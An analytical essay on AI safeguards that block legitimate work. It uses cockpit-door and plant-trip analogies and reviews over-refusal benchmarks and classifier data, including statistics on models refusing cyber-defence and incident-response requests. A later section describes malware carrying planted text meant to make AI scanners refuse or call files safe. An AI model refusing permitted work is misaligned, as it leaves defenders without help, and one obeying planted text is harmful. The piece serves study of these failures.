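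The designers also allowed for pilots who had lost consciousness. An emergency code sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for five seconds. With the ordinary code, it would stay locked. Since a hijacker might force the crew to reveal the emergency code, the pilots can reject the request by moving the switch to LOCK, which disables the keypad for five minutes. They can do this as often as they like. Although the door was built to stop hijackers, locksmiths would call it fail-safe, because it unlocks if the locking system loses power.

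On 24 March 2015, on a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24. Within half a minute the co-pilot, now alone, had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. At 9:34:31 the buzzer used to request entry to the cockpit sounded for one second. The recorders then picked up calls from the cabin, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, from 9:39:30, violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit the ground in the French Alps at 9:41:06, killing all 150 people on board.

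The recorded buzzer was the short one for an ordinary request, not the 15-second one for the emergency code. The emergency code was designed for cases where the pilot could not answer. It would probably not have saved this flight, because the co-pilot was conscious, refusing to answer, and able to reject the code.

BEA found that the people who wrote the cockpit door rules had assumed the threat would come from outside and hadn't fully considered one from inside. It concluded, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It discussed several changes, including a fingerprint reader for the crew, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the door so that the toilet was on the cockpit side. It recommended none of them, because each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and because it considered attacks by outsiders the greater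 danger.

The European regulator had recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. BEA acknowledged that this could help, but warned that it might bring new security risks and noted that earlier cases showed suicide was possible even with two pilots present. The investigators accepted that the cockpit door would occasionally fail in the wrong direction, and devoted much of their analysis to how doctors and airlines could identify unfit pilots before a flight.

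### Choosing a direction without knowing the danger

We can write the choice as a comparison of expected harms. Let q be the probability that the person asking is dangerous, given whatever the control can observe. Let M be the harm from admitting a dangerous person, and B the harm from blocking a legitimate one. Staying shut does less harm on average when

qM > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B / (B + M).

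Suppose M is 1,000 and B is 1, in some common unit of harm. The control should stay shut whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. In an emergency each minute of delay does more harm, so B might be 100, which would raise the break-even probability to about 9%. If a request has a 3% chance of coming from an attacker, it is better to refuse it on an ordinary day and answer it in the emergency.

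This doesn't mean that a control should relax whenever someone declares an emergency, because attackers would declare emergencies too, which raises q, and some emergencies also raise M. But a classifier with a fixed threshold always uses an ordinary day's value of B. A building's fire detectors solve this by sending the lock a signal that B has risen. The cockpit lock had no signal that could distinguish a captain from a hijacker who knew the code. A general-purpose AI service often has little evidence beyond the user's word.

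### How process plants calculate both errors

A chemical plant's safety system monitors a quantity such as pressure and shuts the process down if it reaches a dangerous level. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system doesn't act when the danger is real. The spurious trip rate is how many times per hour or year it shuts the plant down when there is no danger. For AI safeguards, these correspond roughly to missed misuse and false blocks.

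Process engineers have also paid more attention to missed danger than to false alarms. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that IEC 61511, an international standard for process-industry safety systems, requires designers to specify the highest rate of false shutdowns ("spurious trips") they will allow. Neither that standard nor the more general IEC 61508 gives a formula for calculating the rate, and Ye found at least one wrong formula in an industry report that does provide them.

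Needless shutdowns can reduce safety as well as output. Operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, and every restart is an opportunity for human error. Some false activations are immediately dangerous, such as an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, an example from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*.

Plants often use several sensors with a voting rule. A one-out-of-two system shuts the process down if either sensor signals danger, while a two-out-of-three system does so only if at least two sensors signal it. The simplified formulas below combine results from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* with Ye's results for spurious trips.

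| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Dτ/2 | S |
| One-out-of-two | ((1 − β)Dτ)²/3 + βDτ/2 | 2S |
| Two-out-of-three | ((1 − β)Dτ)² + βDτ/2 | 6(1 − β)²S²R + βS |

The symbols are:

- D is the rate, per hour, at which one sensor develops a hidden fault that would stop it from reporting danger.
- τ is the number of hours between tests that would reveal such a fault.
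- S is the rate, per hour, at which one sensor falsely reports danger.
- R is the average number of hours it takes to repair a sensor after a false report.
- β is the share of faults that come from a common cause and affect all the sensors at once. For simplicity, the table uses the same β for hidden faults and false reports.

By the end of a test interval, the probability that a single sensor has developed a hidden fault is about Dτ, and the average over the interval is half that. A one-out-of-two system misses the danger only if both sensors have hidden faults, so the probability is squared, and averaging the square over the interval divides it by three. A two-out-of-three system misses the danger if both sensors in any of the three possible pairs have hidden faults, which multiplies the result by three and cancels the division. Any of the three sensors can give the first false report that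 leads to a spurious trip, but the plant shuts down only if one of the other two also gives one before the first is repaired. The spurious trip rate is therefore 3S × 2SR, or 6S²R.

These approximations are valid only when Dτ and SR are much smaller than 1. They also leave out repair time for hidden faults and any faults that the system detects itself. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives longer formulas that include both and reduce to the ones above when those contributions are negligible.

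This example uses Lundteigen and Rausand's figures of one hidden fault per million hours, a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours) and β = 10%. The other two figures are invented: one false report per 100,000 hours for each sensor, and a 24-hour repair.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers, no common causes | Missed dangers, β = 10% | Spurious trips, no common causes | Spurious trips, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
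| One sensor | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | one in 11 years | one in 11 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | one in 6 years | one in 6 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | one in 7,900 years | one in 113 years |

Adding a second sensor that can shut the plant down on its own makes missed dangers much rarer but doubles false shutdowns. A two-out-of-three arrangement, which shuts the plant down when any two of three sensors detect danger, reduces both errors compared with a single sensor. It is the smallest arrangement that can tolerate one faulty sensor, whether that sensor misses a danger or raises a false alarm.

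Common causes remove most of the apparent benefit. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that they account for about 87% of the two-out-of-three system's remaining probability of failure on demand. Common causes also account for about 99% of its spurious trips, so the trip rate is almost exactly βS, and what the sensors have in common matters much more than how many there are. β has to be estimated separately for each error because, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing in an emergency but can't make it close too early.

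The false reports discussed so far come from faulty sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand add a category they call false demands, in which working equipment responds to the wrong thing. For example, a fire detector may respond to sunlight, or to a welder's torch, whose flame is real but no reason to shut down. Their formula adds the rate of these events to the spurious trip rate with no reduction for voting, presumably because the other detectors may detect the same thing.

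False demands are probably the closest parallel to false blocks by AI safeguards. A classifier that blocks a question about proteins makes the same kind of mistake as a flame detector set off by sunlight, and a better classifier would make fewer of them. But the attack commands in Hugging Face's log were real, like the welder's flame, so better recognition of attack commands wouldn't have helped. The AI provider needs to know who is asking and why, just as plant operators need to know that a welder is at work.

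### Several classifiers on one request

An AI provider that uses several classifiers also has to choose a voting rule. Suppose each classifier blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of harmful ones, and the classifiers' errors are independent.

| When the system blocks | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only classifier flags the request | 0.5% | 10% |
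| Either of two flags it | about 1% | 1% |
| Both of two flag it | 0.0025% | 19% |
| At least two of three flag it | about 0.0075% | 2.8% |

If any classifier can block a request alone, and their false-block rates are p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is close to p₁ + p₂ + … when the rates are small. The layers of a commercial system mostly combine this way, because a trained refusal, a safety classifier or an account flag can each stop a request. Users therefore experience a false-block rate nearer the sum of all the layers' rates, even though a team responsible for one layer may reasonably think its own rate is negligible.

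If two classifiers must agree before a request is blocked, false blocks become much rarer but missed misuse nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built works this way, so an attacker who gets past the light classifier never reaches the more careful one. The designers can limit that risk by setting the light classifier to flag requests even on weak evidence. This seems sensible, since a mistaken flag at the first stage uses some computing but doesn't block anyone.

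The percentages in the table depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Engineers already doubt that assumption for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the calculation of common-cause failures, in which several components fail together for a shared reason, to digital control systems. AI classifiers could also fail together for many reasons, especially if one company trains them on similar examples with similar instructions about what counts as dangerous.

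The subject of a request can also be a common cause. Suppose that 1% of legitimate requests involve security work, and that each of two classifiers blocks half of those and nothing else. Each then has the same overall false-block rate as before, 0.5%. If both must agree to block a request, and their errors are independent within security work, they block a quarter of that work, or 0.25% of all legitimate requests. That is a hundred times the 0.0025% in the table. If either can block a request alone, they block three quarters of security work, but the overall rate is only 0.75%, lower than the table's 1%. A provider could conclude from this lower rate that overlap between its classifiers is limiting false blocks, even though a breach investigator can barely use the model.

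### Where the comparison with plants fails

Unlike a pressure sensor, an AI model's safeguards face people who deliberately try to get past them. If a system misses 1% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse and share it. Like a hidden sensor fault, the weakness persists until somebody tests for it, but many attackers can exploit it at once. A missed-misuse rate measured last month may therefore be too low today, even if nobody has changed the classifier.

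The formulas for spurious trips have no term for an adversary who wants the plant to stop, but attackers might want to cause false blocks. An intruder could fill a victim's logs with text likely to set off the classifiers. Nobody has shown that the agent at Hugging Face left its monologues and test code behind for this purpose, but doing it deliberately looks easy, and it would make false blocks most frequent for the people currently under attack.

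A refusal also differs from a plant shutdown because the emergency continues after it. IEC 61508 classes a spurious shutdown as a "safe failure", which is reasonable for many plants, since the process has stopped and nothing is getting hotter. When an AI model refuses to help during an intrusion, the intruder continues copying credentials and the response team has one fewer tool. If we call that refusal the safe outcome, we count only the harm the model might have done and leave out the harm its answer might have prevented.

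These differences make it unwise to trust the plant formulas with an AI classifier's error rates. Testers can still borrow the practices of counting both kinds of error, working out how layers combine, and measuring how often the layers err on the same request.

### Refusal, fallback and human review

A lock is either open or shut, but AI providers have more options. A plain refusal is the fail-secure option. It suits requests where misuse could be catastrophic, such as help with a nerve agent, because even a small chance that the user is an attacker outweighs serious harm to legitimate users. In a crisis, a clear refusal also lets the user know at once to try something else, which could be better than spending ten minutes on a vague or incomplete answer.

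Fallback to a weaker model is more like running a plant at reduced power. An attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide, which may be little more than what is already available elsewhere. A legitimate user may find that the model can sort log entries by time but can't recognise a new exploit. It may also refuse, as one of Anthropic's Opus models did in the Hugging Face case, or give a confident wrong answer that a tired investigator might rely on. Published fallback rates measure how often the switch happens, but not whether the user could finish the job.

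A provider could also give a partial answer at once and send the rest to a person for review. For Hugging Face's team, a model could probably have produced the timeline and the list of stolen credentials without explaining how any exploit worked. The team could then have started cancelling credentials while a reviewer considered the remaining questions. This looks like the best of the three options for many security tasks, but the system must be able to separate the harmless part of a request from the risky part, and sometimes the user needs the risky part.

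OSHA lets employers lock people inside prisons and mental facilities only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting everyone out in an emergency. Similarly, a provider whose safeguards only a person can lift should arguably have reviewers continuously on duty and a plan for emergencies. A single weekday team would work well in normal times, but if thousands of customers needed review at once, it would fail in the same way as Waymo's remote confirmations.

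The provider then has to decide what happens if no reviewer answers. The request can stay blocked, as the cockpit door stays locked after the ordinary code. Or the system can release the answer after a set time unless someone objects, as the door unlocks after the emergency code. Hospitals often go further and let staff open a restricted record immediately, with a review afterwards. A request whose misuse could kill thousands of people should stay blocked however long the wait. If someone needs help reading an attack log, releasing the answer after a few minutes may be reasonable, because the possible harm from misuse is smaller and delay is damaging.

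A timed release works only if waiting is risky for an attacker. The 15-second delay on a shop's fire exit deters thieves because the alarm is sounding and a guard may be on the way. Someone with a disposable account could wait out the timer, take the answer and abandon the account. A provider would therefore do better to offer timed release only to customers whose identity it has checked, and who would lose access if the later review went against them.

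## Controlled tests: harmless requests put to AI models

A controlled test puts a fixed set of harmless requests to an AI model and counts how many it refuses. The tester knows the total number of requests, which incident reports never give, and can calculate a false-block rate. The tester can also send the same requests to another model, or change one phrase and try again. But the result depends heavily on the choice of requests.

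### From alarming words to both errors

Early tests checked whether models react to a word without understanding its meaning in context, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest from 450 prompts, a mix of harmless requests that sound dangerous and similar requests that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, an archive of 81 models' answers, labels the test as saturated, which usually means that so many models do well that their scores barely differ.

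OR-Bench applied the idea on a larger scale, with about 80,000 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes one set of harmless but sensitive prompts that a model should answer and another of toxic prompts that it should refuse. CyberSecEval 2, Meta's collection of security tests, added a "false refusal rate" for cybersecurity. FORTRESS, which Scale AI published in 2025, measures both over-refusal and successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

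Testers need to measure both false blocks and missed misuse, because a model can avoid all false blocks by answering everything, or catch all misuse by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index, which is a mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the first. The index draws partly on FORTRESS, OR-Bench and CyberSecEval.

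The weights can determine which model scores higher. If refusing harmful requests counted three times as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score about 92. A model that did each 90% of the time would score only 90, even though it would block a third as many legitimate requests.

The index tests commercial models through the developers' own services, so its results can include blocks by classifiers as well as trained refusals. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out areas where context matters a lot. This scope is a reasonable place to start because graders can agree on the right answer, but it makes the index a poor guide to requests like Hugging Face's, which were legitimate only because of who sent them and why.

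### One model with three refusal rates

The same model's false-block rate can be about four times as high on one test as on another. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 open models, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, 4.22% of those in XSTest and 2.80% of those in BOLD, a set based on Wikipedia text about various groups of people.

The audit's two judge models, from different families, agreed closely on whether harmless prompts had been refused but much less on whether answers were unsafe. False blocks may therefore be easier to measure than unsafe answers, at least when everyone agrees that the prompts are harmless.

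Some models had a low rate of one kind of error but a higher rate of the other. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% of harmful prompts and Falcon-3-7B with none, but Falcon refused 9.47% of harmless ones. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Al Hasan and Biswas think a developer's training choices matter more than a model's size, although they had too few generations per family to establish this statistically.

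An average over a whole test can hide large differences between subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. Comparing subjects by their raw refusal rates can mislead too, because one subject may simply come with more toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on the group's harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the whole test) + (refusal rate on its toxic prompts × share of toxic prompts in the whole test).

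The correction changed some groups' rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

These results are all for trained refusals. Results vary more for safeguards added around a model, as *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found in a comparison that counted both partial and full refusals. A defence called Self-Defend fully refused more than half of the XSTest prompts when paired with a Gemma model. Defences mostly refused more often on XSTest than on Open Assistant, a set of more ordinary requests, but a filter labelled PPL refused many of the ordinary requests too. PPL normally stands for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A filter of that kind would probably tend to block legitimate requests containing server logs or scrambled malware, because such text is inherently improbable.

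Better training examples can reduce false blocks. Xue and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, once with about 22,000 general harmless examples mixed in and once with only 248 harmless examples derived from the harmful requests. The model refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems after training with the general examples, but only 0.99% after training with the 248. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, refusals fell only from 99.85% to 59.21%, and on one test of harmful requests the model's failures rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The improvement was greatest for requests that looked nothing like misuse, so the method might help an incident responder much less.

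### Real requests from a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students typed these requests while trying to keep computers running, whereas most benchmark prompts are written by people or AI models to be tricky. Because the event was authorised, the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a false block.

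The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The overall rate is close to the simple average of the three, so each model probably received about 800 requests. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis.

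Campbell and colleagues then compared requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words with requests containing none. They made a similar comparison for statements of authority, such as a student's remark that the work was for a sanctioned competition. The table adds approximate group sizes, calculated from the percentages. If v is the share of requests with attack-related words, then 30.5v + 11.2(1 − v) = 12.2, so v is about 5%.

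| Requests | Refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a statement of authority | 21.8% | 130 |
| Without a statement of authority | 11.6% | 2,260 |
| With attack vocabulary and a statement of authority | 50.0% | 10 |
| With attack vocabulary but no statement of authority | 28.7% | 110 |

The 50% rate, which Campbell and colleagues call the highest in the dataset, therefore comes from about five refusals out of ten requests. With so few requests, the underlying refusal rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

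Requests with attack words were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, but there were so few of them that about 255 of the 291 refusals went to requests with none of the eleven words. The researchers also tried to predict refusals, scoring each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is guessing. Attack words and statements of authority together scored only 0.572, while a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827.

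So the models were reacting to the request's overall resemblance to something harmful more than to keywords, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the problem largely as keyword matching. This resemblance is harder for a user to avoid, because replacing an alarming word with a polite synonym leaves most of the request unchanged.

### Checking the competition figures

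The refusal percentages look more certain than they are. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. To check the software, three of the researchers read 200 replies. The software had classed 50% of these as refusals, the readers classed 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that the software wrongly counted 35 replies as refusals and missed five real ones.

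Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow. Half of the replies in the check counted as refusals, compared with 12.2% in the full data, so the 200 can't be an ordinary random sample. Suppose the researchers drew 100 replies that the software had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Then 65% of flagged replies and 5% of unflagged ones were real refusals, and the corrected overall rate is

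0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123.

On that assumption, the total is about right, because roughly a third of the counted refusals were not refusals and the software missed about as many real ones. This estimate is rough, since it depends on only five missed refusals, but it gives no reason to think the true rate was much lower than 12%.

Comparisons between tasks have a worse problem, because the software counted phrases such as "potentially dangerous" and "potentially malicious" as refusals. A helpful guide to hardening a server might include advice to disable potentially dangerous services, and the software would have recorded it as a refusal. Such errors could explain part of the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening, which is a strange task to have the highest rate if models refuse requests because they resemble attacks.

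The zero for log analysis is also misleading. The software put each request in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis was the last of eight. A student's request about signs of a breach in a log would have gone under incident response. The requests left in the log category had few alarming words of any kind, so the zero is almost no evidence about logs like the one at Hugging Face.

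Campbell and colleagues count vague answers that avoid useful detail as refusals in their 12.2% rate, but Campbell's own summary says that the rate covers outright refusals and would be higher if it included such answers.

The difference between 21.8% and 11.6% doesn't prove that stating one's authority makes models refuse more often, because the two groups contained different requests. Students may have mentioned the competition mainly when asking for something they expected a model to refuse. If half of the requests with such statements concerned malware, and models refused 34% of those and 10% of the rest, the combined rate would be 22% even if the statements had no effect. This is the mixing problem that Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for.

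Campbell and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a test that removed the statements of authority from the requests but kept the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. For about 130 requests, that is a drop from 28 refusals to 18.

The drop may not be entirely due to the missing statements. The paper describes rewording the refused requests. If the researchers retested only those, the refusal rate could fall but not rise, and some of the ten answers may have come by chance, because models often respond differently to the same words. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes security specialists getting a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Sending the original requests again unchanged would have shown how many refusals disappear by chance.

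The rewording also changed other things. In the example the paper prints, a student wants an automated password-testing tool for a team try-out, and the new version replaces the stated purpose as well as the reference to the competition. The student's original request also wasn't quite emergency defence.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a statement of authority helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm. Either result is plausible, because attackers often claim to be authorised, and training on many such claims may make a model less likely to accept them. Campbell also reports that describing damage already under way made models slightly more likely to help, though he gives no figures and says the effect disappeared when the request contained attack vocabulary.

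The researchers planned to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their results don't include the correlation. It would have given some indication of whether refusals lost teams points. The study also didn't test requests that resemble the students' but that a model should refuse, so Llama's lower refusal rate (6.6%, against Claude's 19.5%) could reflect either better judgement or simply less caution.

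All three models date from 2024. Since then, developers have changed how they train models and have added separate classifiers to many of them, so the 12.2% is not a reliable estimate for models sold today. The study is still useful because its requests came from people under pressure, and a tester could send the same requests to current models.

### Exams that safeguards interrupted

Some evidence on newer safeguards comes from tests meant to measure something else. In June 2026, several organisations ran their usual benchmarks on Claude Fable 5 and found that its classifiers blocked some of the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the results.

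The largest effect was on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing firm Vals AI let the older Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and the pair scored 93.18%, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted every block as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The difference of 37.62 percentage points comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the exam, even though its questions are harmless.

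Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Anyone who looked only at it would have concluded that the safeguards had almost no downside.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 made up for the blocks on GPQA because Opus 4.8 could already answer most of the questions. It was less effective on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks its safeguards handed to Opus 4.8 partway through. Those tasks don't seem to have been harder, since Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% when it was given the tasks Fable 5 had done alone. The pass rate probably fell because Opus 4.8 is the weaker model.

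The share of tasks affected is less clear. A combined pass rate of 22.0% would fit a share nearer 15% than the reported 35%, unless the evaluators averaged the results differently.

Anthropic has since changed these safeguards. Its newer cybersecurity classifier flags more harmless work, but the fallback for biology questions is now Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranks Opus 5 above Fable 5, so a biologist may lose little from the switch if Opus 5 doesn't refuse too.

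Testing has changed too. The same ranking lists the model as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)", so readers can see that the score belongs to more than one model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classes GPQA Diamond as a legacy test, so comparing Fable 5 with its successors may require a different test. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, which makes a score from June a poor guide to what a user would get in December.

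Exam questions also differ greatly from emergency work. The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, is a closer test. It has AI agents find and repair weaknesses in real software, and it charts safety blocks alongside successes. One part has 120 tasks and another has 131. The company keeps two of the three sets of tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Agents work from source code and don't have to build a working exploit. So far, the index measures whether safeguards obstruct security reviews done outside an emergency. It doesn't yet cover incident response, where a user has to give the model material left behind by an attack, but Artificial Analysis plans to add it.

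### Refusals that attackers provoke

Benchmark prompts are fixed, but in a real attack the intruder writes part of what the defender's model reads and can plant text there to make the model refuse. In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reported that researchers at the security company ESET had found an example of this in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The group had planted text that did nothing when the script ran, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Researchers have found similar text in booby-trapped software packages.

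ESET's description of an attempt does not show that the trick works. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that carried text meant to influence an AI system. The most effective techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers every kind of planted text, including false assurances that a file is harmless, so the success rate for text meant to provoke a refusal could be much higher or lower.

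Even an unreliable trick is worth trying if it takes the attacker only a few lines of text. Fetterman found one such message copied word for word into nine later scripts by at least four different people or groups. He also points out that the text has to be readable for the AI system to react to it, so defenders can search for it.

Fetterman's main advice is to build analysis tools that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as instructions. This should help against text instructing the model to call a file safe. It may not help when text in the sample provokes a refusal, because the subject alone can trigger a safety classifier. A provider could tell the classifier which part of a request is quoted evidence, but an attacker seeking help with a dangerous subject could then label their question as evidence too.

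Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) urges security teams to audit their own refusal rates. Such an audit is more relevant than a public benchmark because it uses the team's own material, but a low average could still hide frequent refusals of malicious files. Suppose a scanner is given 1,000 files, of which 10 are malicious and contain planted text. If it refuses 0.5% of the harmless files and 35% of the malicious ones, it refuses about eight or nine files in total. That is under 1% of all the files, but it leaves about a third of the malicious ones unread.

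False blocks during an attack are therefore more likely for material that resembles misuse, which incident responders can't avoid, and an attacker can make them more likely still. This makes any forecast unreliable if it uses a benchmark's average rate and treats each block as independent. How a scanner handles refusals also matters. If it passes every file it declines to read, an attacker can get a file through by planting text that triggers a refusal. Sending those files to a person instead gives the defender a useful warning.

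## Live traffic and user reports: what AI companies count

A benchmark contains requests that a tester chose. An AI company can also measure false blocks on the requests its customers send, though what it learns depends on what it counts. Usually nobody else has records of all those requests.

### How a company can measure false blocks

In a silent trial, the company runs a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. The classifier marks the requests it would have stopped, the model answers them anyway, and staff review those requests later. This spares users the new classifier's false blocks and lets the company compare two versions on the same requests. But a silent trial can't show whether people would reword a blocked request, retry it or give up. It is also a poor option for a new model with dangerous abilities, because the model would answer the dangerous requests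 too. The company could instead run the new classifier silently behind an older one, or on the traffic of a weaker model.

A silent trial produces a count of flags, some of which are correct. To find out how many are false, reviewers have to read and label a sample. When nearly all traffic is legitimate,

false-block rate ≈ share of requests flagged × share of flags that reviewers judge legitimate.

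Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 requests, and reviewers read a random 400 of the flagged ones and judge 300 of them legitimate. The false-block rate is then about 0.5% × 75%, or 0.375% of all requests, with sampling error putting it between roughly 0.35% and 0.40%. The sample is large enough to estimate the overall rate, but not the rate for a small profession. If incident responders send one in 500 of the flagged requests, a sample of 400 will probably contain one of theirs or none, so the company would have to sample their requests separately.

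Reviewers, like the classifier, see only the text of a request, so they may label the blocking of a breach investigator as correct. Labelled samples therefore probably undercount mistaken blocks in cases like Hugging Face's.

Reviewers can label only the traffic that a company has kept. Anthropic stores all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and then deletes nearly all of it. If an organisation spends six weeks recovering from an attack before it complains about being blocked, the company may have already deleted the relevant traffic.

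Counting fallbacks is easier, because software can do it without anyone reading the requests, but it misses some blocks. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching to a weaker model, in which case a block pauses the conversation. When switching is on, the weaker model can also block the request. In a crisis, the number of requests that no model answered probably matters more than the number of fallbacks.

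A company can also count successful appeals, meaning complaints that it investigates and upholds, but this gives only a minimum number of false blocks. If one wrongly blocked user in 10 complains, 50 upheld appeals represent 500 false blocks, and if one in 200 does, they represent 10,000. People are especially unlikely to fill in a form during an emergency. Applications to a verified-access programme are another sign of false blocks, but they come mostly from people who had time to plan.

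Companies may also give the two kinds of error different amounts of attention. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor, around the clock, the main channels through which people report ways to bypass its safeguards. Its help page for blocked users has a "Send feedback" button but gives no response time.

### Fable 5's published figures

Cunningham and colleagues report that two generations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.38% and 0.05% of live traffic. These figures include any correct flags. Neither can be used as a rate for Fable 5, because Anthropic's older classifiers covered only a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries.

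Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It said the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it refined them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More flags on harmless coding and debugging, with no figure |
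| 6 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic published the figure of under 5% on launch day and attributed it to "early data", which must have come from before the public had used the model much, if at all. Three days later, the company suspended access to Fable 5 because of the government's export controls. The model came back with a different cybersecurity classifier, so the best-known figure about its safeguards describes a combination of model and classifier that the public used for about three days.

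The 5% also excluded the hidden restriction on building frontier AI models, which involved no fallback until Anthropic made it visible. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have degraded at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the share. Still, a restriction with a negligible effect on Anthropic's customers as a whole could be a serious problem for a few of them.

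For the August change, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. The 85% reduction comes from the company's own testing across its products. Anthropic says it also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't report how often the classifier misses misuse. We therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from making the classifier more accurate and how much from making it more permissive.

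The change helped some users much more than others. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and more support for clinicians. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. In an outbreak, a family doctor would probably have noticed the improvement, but a virologist might not have. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform before it reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so for a while a hospital could get a different result for the same question depending on where it had bought access.

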